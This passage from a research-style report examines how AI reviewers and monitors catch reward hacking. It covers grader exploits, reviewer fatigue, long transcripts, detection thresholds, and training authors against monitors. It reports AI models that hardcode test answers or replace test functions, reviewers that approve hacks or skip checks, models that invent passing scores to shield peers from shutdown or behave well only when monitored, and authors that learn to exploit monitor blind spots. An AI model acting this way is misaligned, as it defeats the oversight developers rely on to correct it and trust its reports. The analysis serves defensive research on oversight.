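| Test changed and then restored | Compare files after every action | Was it an experiment or part of a cheat? |
| Lookup table of test values | Search the solution for those values | Does the task justify the values? |
| Special case without test values | Try new inputs, if the correct answers are known | Does the rule follow from the task? |
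| Downloaded answers | Record network use | Did the task allow that source? |
| Comments added only to raise a score | No reliable check | Do the comments help a reader? |

Developers can remove some of these opportunities before review. *BenchShield* estimated the effect of running the grader in a separate environment and having it accept only the files it needs. This would close the known routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks in the categories that cover hidden answers, control of the grader, unauthorised files and forged scores. It would close none of the routes that depend on a grader treating a crash as a success or accepting work that does not do what the task intended.

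## Do model reviewers tire as people do?

A model doesn't tire from one review to the next, because every new conversation starts with the same weights. But many models miss more when they have more to read, and the transcripts that expose reward hacking can be very long. People also tend to miss more in large reviews and long sessions, and they are especially bad at noticing rare events.

### Large reviews at Cisco

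AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a ten-month study at the technology company Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before adding it to the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which makes the review software they used, analysed the results.

Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines of code. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines and was also low when reviewers read quickly. Smart Bear therefore recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The time limit comes partly from the other two limits (400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour), so it isn't separate evidence that reviewers at Cisco got tired.

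The study also shows only an association. A large change may contain fewer defects per line, for instance if a developer has renamed a function throughout a project. Reviewers who go slowly may find more defects because they read more carefully, but finding more defects could also slow them down, since recording and discussing defects takes time. And defect density leaves out the defects that reviewers missed, so it doesn't measure recall.

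*Does Order Matter?* (2026) links the size of a change to the likelihood of hidden bugs. It suggests that small changes can lack context, while large ones spread a reviewer's attention across too many files. It recommends keeping related files together rather than aiming for a fixed number of files.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had added comments to guide the reviewers, who then found very few defects. The authors might have fixed their mistakes while explaining the code, or their comments might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the comments or looked elsewhere in the code. Smart Bear's finding is less reassuring for reward hacking, because model reviewers on ImpossibleBench and TRACE sometimes accepted an agent's account of its own hack.

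### Watching for rare events

Laboratory experiments separate time on a task from the difficulty of the material. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could work before they began to miss signals. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a circle every second, and reported when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its movements. Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, but a half-hour break restored their performance.

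Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of disagreement about what causes it. People may become worse at telling signals from other events, may want stronger evidence before they report one, or may simply stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory describes the first two changes with separate measures, which also apply to code review:

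d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer separates hacks from honest work. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything. The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer's results might change during a long session.

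| State of the reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wants stronger evidence | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less able to recognise hacks | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ignores half of the work | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The reviewer in the last row judges the work it reads as well as ever, but its results suggest both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate give this as one reason the cause of the decrement is hard to identify. Asking the reviewer to flag more would help in the second row, but would do little in the last, where the reviewer has stopped looking.

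People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) uses data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

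People may miss rare targets because, when they seldom find anything, they stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to report a target. Their attention may also drift, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Those who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with a cancer from those without did not change significantly, so the feedback mainly made them more willing to report a cancer.

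*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that adding known targets to the search and telling people whether they found them can also help. The benefit was greatest for the kinds of target the researchers had added. A developer could plant known hacks in the work that people review, but this might not help them notice other kinds.

Specialists doing real work may not show the decline over time that Mackworth found. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. About 1% of the women had cancer. The share of cancers the experts found did not change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a long break. They called back fewer healthy women as they went on, and their average time per woman fell from 74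 to 55 seconds.

These experts chose their own pace and breaks, and knew that missing a cancer could be fatal. The data are observational, but in part of the study two experts read the same mammograms in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the trend was probably not due to easier cases coming later. Long sessions do not necessarily make a skilled reviewer miss more, although the study does not show how well the same experts would do if cancers were more common.

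### One dangerous command

Anthropic compared people with a model on the same decisions before making auto mode, its automated check on an agent's actions, the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%.

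| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, the drop in people's attention during a long task, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

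The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers protecting their own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment and didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing auto mode as the new default for its product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones either side would have blocked. None of the commands tested whether a reviewer could recognise reward hacking.

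In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that they give them little attention, although most of the requests are probably harmless. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. People may review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

### What happens when a transcript gets longer

Auto mode's rate was steady, but other model reviewers may do worse on long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) varied transcript length directly, though it tested for privacy leaks rather than reward hacking. In the test, an assistant serves several customers, and one asks for personal data, such as a delivery address. The assistant replies with an address, but the transcript doesn't show whether it belongs to that customer or another.

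To find out, Xu ran the same request again after changing the other customer's data. If the address in the reply changed too, the assistant had leaked it. Seven models received both transcripts and a rule telling them to block the reply if the two values differed. Xu scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = [recall + (1 − false positive rate)] / 2

The seven models averaged 90.0% on transcripts with a single exchange and 86.3% on transcripts with 16 turns, where guessing would score 50%. Xu then varied the length from 2 to 64 turns, always keeping the important value in the middle. Five models held steady or improved by up to nine percentage points. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B were nearly perfect on short transcripts but lost up to 39 points as the transcripts got longer and ended close to chance.

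The average therefore describes none of the models well, and the two models' scores on short transcripts did not predict their collapse. Most of the seven are older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the transcripts were artificial. The task is also simpler than finding a hack, because the rule specified exactly what to compare.

*LongGuard* (2026) also found large differences between models in a test of classifiers that detect unsafe messages. Two continued to work well on long inputs, three missed more when the unsafe text was in the middle, and two detected almost nothing in inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

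Coding transcripts can be much longer, often exceeding 500,000 tokens. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on coding transcripts containing dangerous actions. All three missed these actions at least twice as often when the transcripts also contained a very large amount of ordinary work. The added work was harmless, so the dangerous actions were no harder to recognise. This is good evidence that length alone can make even recent models worse at reviewing, although the actions were sabotage and data theft rather than gamed tests.

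Many other comparisons cannot separate length from difficulty. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the F1 scores of model code reviewers fell from 0.66–0.80 on small changes to 0.04–0.07 on changes of more than 50 lines. But the small changes were mostly artificial examples, and the large ones came from real projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 on the artificial examples and 0.07 on the real ones, so the fall could be due to the type of code as much as its size.

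In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge's score for catching rogue agents early fell from 0.71 on transcripts of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on those of 15 to 20. The score of a static analyser, a program that applies fixed rules, fell proportionally more, from 0.34 to 0.18. Fatigue can't explain the analyser's drop, so the longer transcripts were probably harder in other ways too.

The task being measured can also get harder as transcripts grow. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested methods for finding the step that caused an agent to fail. Existing methods were 35% to 50% accurate on short transcripts and less than 15% accurate on long ones. But random guessing would also be less accurate on long transcripts, because they have more steps to choose from.

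Experiments that keep the task fixed are more informative. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks and found that the models became less reliable as the input grew. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 real code changes with different amounts of context. Given only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added the contents of the files, and worse again with the fullest context.

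This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 reviewed better with access to the whole repository. The results may differ because Kumar put the extra material in the prompt, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed and run the code. If so, developers should make files available to a reviewer without making it read them all.

### Keeping long reviews reliable

Long transcripts can cause false alarms as well as misses. *Paranoid Monitors* tested monitors on transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. When transcripts were longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave honest ones higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. When the work was split into two stages, one that extracted the facts and one that judged them, every model tested again gave the malicious transcripts higher scores.

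Another approach is to review the work while the agent is still doing it. The LessWrong summary of *Classifier Context Rot* reports that more frequent checks help, because some come soon after the dangerous action. Reminding the monitor after every tool call what to look for helped it find obvious actions, but not subtle ones hidden in long transcripts. More reasoning usually helped too. Training GPT-4.1 on examples of the task improved its results mainly on very similar examples.

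A reviewer could also read only the most recent steps. In *StepShield*, a judge had 62% recall when it saw the five preceding steps, 60% when it saw all of them and 58% when it saw only the current one. These differences are small, and a reviewer with a short window could miss a reward hack that depends on distant steps, such as an agent reading the expected outputs early and writing them into its solution much later. The reviewer could keep track of that connection by carrying a list of facts from one check to the next.

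A developer can also start a new instance for each part of a long review, so that each part begins without the earlier conversation. Continuing in the same instance may work less well. In Song's experiment, Claude did significantly worse in its second round of self-review than a fresh instance did.

### The people who read the reviews

Even if a model reviewer never tires, the people who read its comments may stop paying attention. OpenAI therefore designed its code reviewer to favour precision over recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

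The reviewer has done well by these standards. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. But neither figure counts the problems the reviewer left out, and a stricter threshold for reporting them does more harm when the aim is to catch rare hacks.

The cost can be estimated with the hypothetical reviewer from the first section, which had 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Suppose it reads 1,000 runs, eight of which are hacks, roughly the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer changes its threshold while its d′ stays at 2.9, signal detection theory predicts these results:

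| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Hacks caught (of 8) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 95% | 7.6 | 99 | 7% |
| Middle | 2% | 80% | 6.4 | 20 | 24% |
| Strict | 0.2% | 51% | 4.1 | 2 | 67% |

The strict reviewer would be much more pleasant to use, but it would miss about half of the hacks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed hack does. The next table applies OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment, given in the previous section, to the same 1,000 runs. As before, every flag takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten.

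| Time saved by catching one hack | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −18 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 10 hours | 50 hours | 59 hours | 40 hours |
| 40 hours | 278 hours | 251 hours | 161 hours |

The strict threshold is best if a hack is no worse than a small bug, but if catching one saves a week of work, the loose threshold is best, even though 93% of its flags are wrong. The setting OpenAI chose for ordinary bugs may therefore be too strict for reward hacking. For the automated checks it uses in training, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms.

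The formula assumes that people check every flag equally well, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that they may not. With the loose threshold, only 1 flag in 14 is a hack, so a tired reader may begin to dismiss them all. The reader has much more reason to take each flag seriously with the strict threshold, where 2 in 3 are hacks. The loose threshold may therefore catch fewer hacks in practice than the table predicts.

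One solution is to send developers only the strongest warnings and put weaker ones in a separate list for someone whose job is to look for reward hacking. That person could read the list in short sessions with breaks. OpenAI's reviewer already accepts instructions ranging from reporting only the most certain problems to reporting as many as possible, so the same model could produce both sets of warnings.

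Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Asking a person to reread all the approved runs would be a weak safeguard, because so few of those runs are hacks. With the middle threshold, the rate is about one in 600 (0.16%). When illegal items appeared less often than roughly that, Airport Scanner players missed nearly three-quarters of them.

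## What if the reviewer games its own task, or the author is trained on its verdicts?

A reviewer may approve a reward hack because it missed the shortcut, because it saw the shortcut and considered it acceptable, or because it never checked the work. Two instances of one model can share any of these failings, and each failing needs a different remedy. Training the author on the reviewer's verdicts creates a further problem, because the author then gets more reward for hacks that the reviewer misses.

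### Knowledge, standards and disposition

Suppose a reviewer approves the sorting function with the lookup table. It may lack knowledge, for instance that the table's entries are the test inputs. It may have a lax standard and accept any code that passes the tests. Or it may be disposed to take shortcuts and approve the work after reading only the message that all tests passed.

Approving without checking can be a form of reward hacking by the reviewer. Suppose a developer scores a reviewer by how often its verdicts are right, and 0.8% of the runs it reads are hacks, as with GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests. A reviewer that approves everything is right 99.2% of the time. A reviewer that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs is right 97.9% of the time, because its false alarms outnumber the hacks it catches. Training a reviewer on this score would therefore favour approving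 everything.

| Failing | Sign in the review | Test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | It misdescribes the code or never mentions the shortcut | Point out the shortcut and ask again | Better evidence, or a reviewer that misses different things |
| Lax standard | It describes the shortcut and approves it | State a rule against the shortcut and ask again | An explicit definition of cheating |
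| Disposition to take shortcuts | It reaches a verdict without making the checks the task needs | Compare its report with its tool calls | Compulsory checks that leave a record |

Earlier results include likely examples of the first two. The models that kept misreading the same medical images lacked knowledge. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite approved runs with unrequested orders, it had usually noticed the orders, so its standard was probably lax.

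The tests in the table need controls. When a developer points out a lookup table to the reviewer, the reviewer also learns that the developer is suspicious of it. The developer should point out harmless features of honest programs in the same way. If the reviewer flags those too, it is only following the hint.

### A lax standard

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) directly changed a model's standard by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training tasks. They then showed it programs that had gamed their tests by hardcoding the expected answers or exiting before the tests could run. Some programs appeared as the model's own reply and others as the work of another AI. The researchers asked the model questions such as whether the output was good behaviour and whether developers should encourage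 it, and GPT-4o scored how approving the answers were.

The retrained model was more approving than the original in both cases. It probably didn't lack knowledge of the hacks, because the prompt shown with each program described both and gave examples. It was also lenient toward another AI's work, so favouritism doesn't explain the result. Starting a new conversation or hiding the author's name would therefore not make such a reviewer stricter. However, the experiment measured opinions, and a model that approves of a hack might still report it if instructed to.

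A strict written rule against hacking doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. When they then trained the model on coding tasks with loopholes, it still learned to hack. Continuing to reward it for following the rules did not reduce the hacking.

In a parallel experiment, the same researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests. The models previously trained on the rules argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model without that training. A reviewer with a rule against special cases could likewise decide that the one it is reviewing is an exception. Developers will learn more about a reviewer by testing it on known hacks than by asking what it thinks of hacking.

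### Reviewers that skip the checks

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gave model judges the means to test a program but did not require them to use it. The programs simulated processes such as loan applications and answered what-if questions about them. One program reproduced every past outcome correctly but assumed that each applicant took a day to fill in a form, because every applicant in the records had. When the question was what would happen if someone finished in a second, the program predicted a time that was a day too late. The error was accidental, but like the sorting function, the program worked only on cases it had already been given.

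The judges could run the program on any input, over up to eight turns. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran it in only 41.8% of its reviews and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 50, and they decided the rest by reading.

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable, since reading may settle an easy case. In the main test, Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, but it judged only 32 answers from programs written by Claude models. Haiku judged 679 and accepted eight wrong ones. These figures show that a reviewer with a sandbox often doesn't use it, but not that the judges were gaming anything or that running the program would have prevented Haiku's eight errors.

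The researchers' own system, Vouch, leaves no such choice. Its tests target the change in question, for instance by altering the same input for a different applicant and checking that the result changes. Vouch accepted none of the wrong answers among Haiku's 679, though it also seems to have rejected more correct ones.

To test whether a reviewer skips running code out of laziness or for good reason, a developer could plant hacks that are hard to spot by reading the code but obvious after one run. If the reviewer still doesn't run the code, it judges poorly when to check. If it runs the code only when told that someone will read its log, a tendency to take shortcuts explains its behaviour better than poor judgement does.

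### When the reviewer has learned to hack

A model that has learned to game its own tests might also game its reviews. Most of the evidence is indirect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on Anthropic's coding tasks with exploitable loopholes. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, which would make them poor reviewers, and they cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims.

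Taylor and colleagues (2025) built *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of harmless tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed scoring method. One task is to write a thank-you note, which is scored by counting words such as "grateful". They too report that models that learned to hack such tasks misbehaved elsewhere. A developer could use a similar design to test reviewers directly, by telling a reviewer that its score depends on the number of comments it makes and seeing whether it pads the review.

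Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models have found weaker or less consistent effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at UK AISI. The models reliably learned to reward hack, but did not reliably develop wider misbehaviour. In the test closest to code review, the model is told that a new system will soon monitor it for misalignment, and is given an opportunity to interfere. Across the hacking runs they list, 1% to 18% of responses on this test were misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also contrasts the strong, consistent effects at Anthropic with the patchy ones at UK AISI.

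How the developer describes the hacks during training may also matter. In Jose and Stastny's version, Llama learned to hack in nearly every attempt and became more misaligned on other tests. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked, but it scored close to models that had never learned to hack on those other tests. But models trained on the documents with the same message became more misaligned after learning to hack than models trained without them. A reviewer's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how later training will change the reviewer.

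These evaluations measure whether a model would undermine oversight, not how well it would review code. A direct test would give a model the same known hacks before and after it learned to hack, and compare its recall and false positive rate. Recall could even rise, because the model would have learned what hacks look like. If recall fell but the model could still explain each hack on request, the drop would come from a change in its standard or disposition, not from lost knowledge.

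### Leniency without intent

Copies of a model can review each other's work leniently without intending to. Some researchers worry about deliberate collusion, in which a reviewer recognises another copy's work and chooses not to report it. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias has a similar result in models that are not scheming.

A reviewer games its task intentionally if it changes its verdict because of what the verdict will do. A developer could test for this by keeping the hack fixed and varying the consequences of flagging it. If the reviewer flags the hack when nothing depends on the verdict, but approves it when a flag would shut the author down, a lack of knowledge can't explain the approval. Changing the verdict only for copies of itself would suggest loyalty to its own model, and changing it only when it believes nobody is watching would suggest concealment.

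Some experiments have found behaviour of this kind, though not with reward hacks. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI agent from shutdown without being asked. In one scenario, a model had to score 20 of the other agent's answers, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's removal. The answers deserved a failing score, but some models invented a passing one. Models more often protected agents with a record of good cooperation, and some complied with instructions only when they expected to be monitored.

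*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. When it replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the human about as much as they had the AI. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be loyalty to other AIs, let alone to copies of the same model.

The replication also examined what the models wrote before they acted. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. Another model classified the transcripts, but this kind of evidence would support a claim of intent. Other results fit a strategic explanation less well. Smaller Qwen3.5 models generally protected their peers more than larger ones did, and the researchers suggest that weak models may do so without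 malice.

Ordinary code review gives a model less reason to protect the author, since the reviewer usually isn't told what will happen to it. Developers can leave those consequences out of the prompt. They should also treat an open refusal differently from a false score, because after a refusal they at least know that no review took place. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes declined the scoring task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

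### Training the author on the verdicts

A reviewer can also be part of the author's training. It reads each attempt at a task, and the author earns less reward for any attempt it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code.

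They tried two realistic monitors: a judge running on the much larger Qwen3 235B, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the author's internal activity. They ran each experiment ten times and counted a run as reward hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the model's rate of correct answers collapsed. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by reversing a randomly chosen share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at reducing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

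The rewards help to explain why accuracy of 90% can be enough. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. By the time hacking emerged, it could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. If a is the monitor's accuracy and s the share of problems the model can solve, the average rewards are

hacking = 3.5 − 3a

trying = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

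With s at 35%, these give the following results:

| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%, so hacking should still have been the better option under the 70% monitor. Yet that monitor matched or beat the real monitors, which suggests that the real ones provided little protection.

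The formula also shows why task difficulty matters. With a 90% accurate monitor, honest work earns more reward than hacking once the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

### Why consistent errors are worse than random ones

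The calculation assumes that every hack is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches every hack except those of one kind it doesn't recognise, which make up a tenth of the total. Its recall is 90% in both cases, but the author's rewards are very different.

| What the author does | Reward if errors are random | Reward if errors are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a hack of the familiar kind | 0.8 | 0.5 |
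| Uses a hack of the unrecognised kind | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Tries to solve the problem | 1.25 | 1.25 |

No kind of hack gets more reward than honest work if the reviewer's errors are random, but if they are consistent, one kind gets nearly three times as much, and training will reinforce it if the author ever comes across it. The author then produces more of the hacks that the reviewer misses, so a recall of 90% measured on the original mixture no longer applies. This can happen even if the author has no plan to deceive anyone. *It's Just a Small Weapon* cites a related result from Baker and colleagues, who found that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intent.

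Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a weak predictor of how well a reviewer will do in training. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that had scored about equally well beforehand. The more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as the author adapted. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the author solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate. In another experiment, the author wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A probe that had detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data detected only about 30% of those that emerged during the author's training.

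Harsher penalties reduced hacking, but they also made the monitor's verdict a larger part of what the author was learning to satisfy. Under the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Combining a more sensitive monitor, a more capable judge and easier problems eliminated the hacking on the biographies. These results come from one small model that did not reason in writing, and from loopholes the researchers already knew about, so larger models on ordinary tasks may adapt more or less than this one did.

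### Using the same reviewer after training

A developer might train an author with a reviewer and then use the same reviewer to check the finished model's work. The reviewer's figures could then look best when it has become least useful. In this hypothetical example, the author does 1,000 tasks before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 40 |
| Hacks flagged | 80 | 4 |
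| Hacks missed | 20 | 36 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |

Hacking falls by 60%, but more hacks reach the developer than before. The number of correct flags falls by 95%, because the remaining hacks are mostly ones that the reviewer doesn't recognise. A developer who sees only the flags would therefore think the result was a great success.

Switching to a different model for the final review may help less than it seems. In three runs, Wong and colleagues also tested three judges that were not used in training. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up better. But correlated errors would produce this result, since an author that adapts to one judge's blind spots also adapts to any that the other judges share.

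A fresh instance of the newly trained author is also a doubtful replacement. Both instances use the same weights, so training that changes the author's behaviour can also change the reviewer's standard, as the artificial documents changed Llama's. After each round of training, the developer should measure recall again on known hacks that weren't used in training. Some of these should be hacks the new author produced, found by a method the training didn't use, such as hidden tests or a person reading a random sample of approved work.
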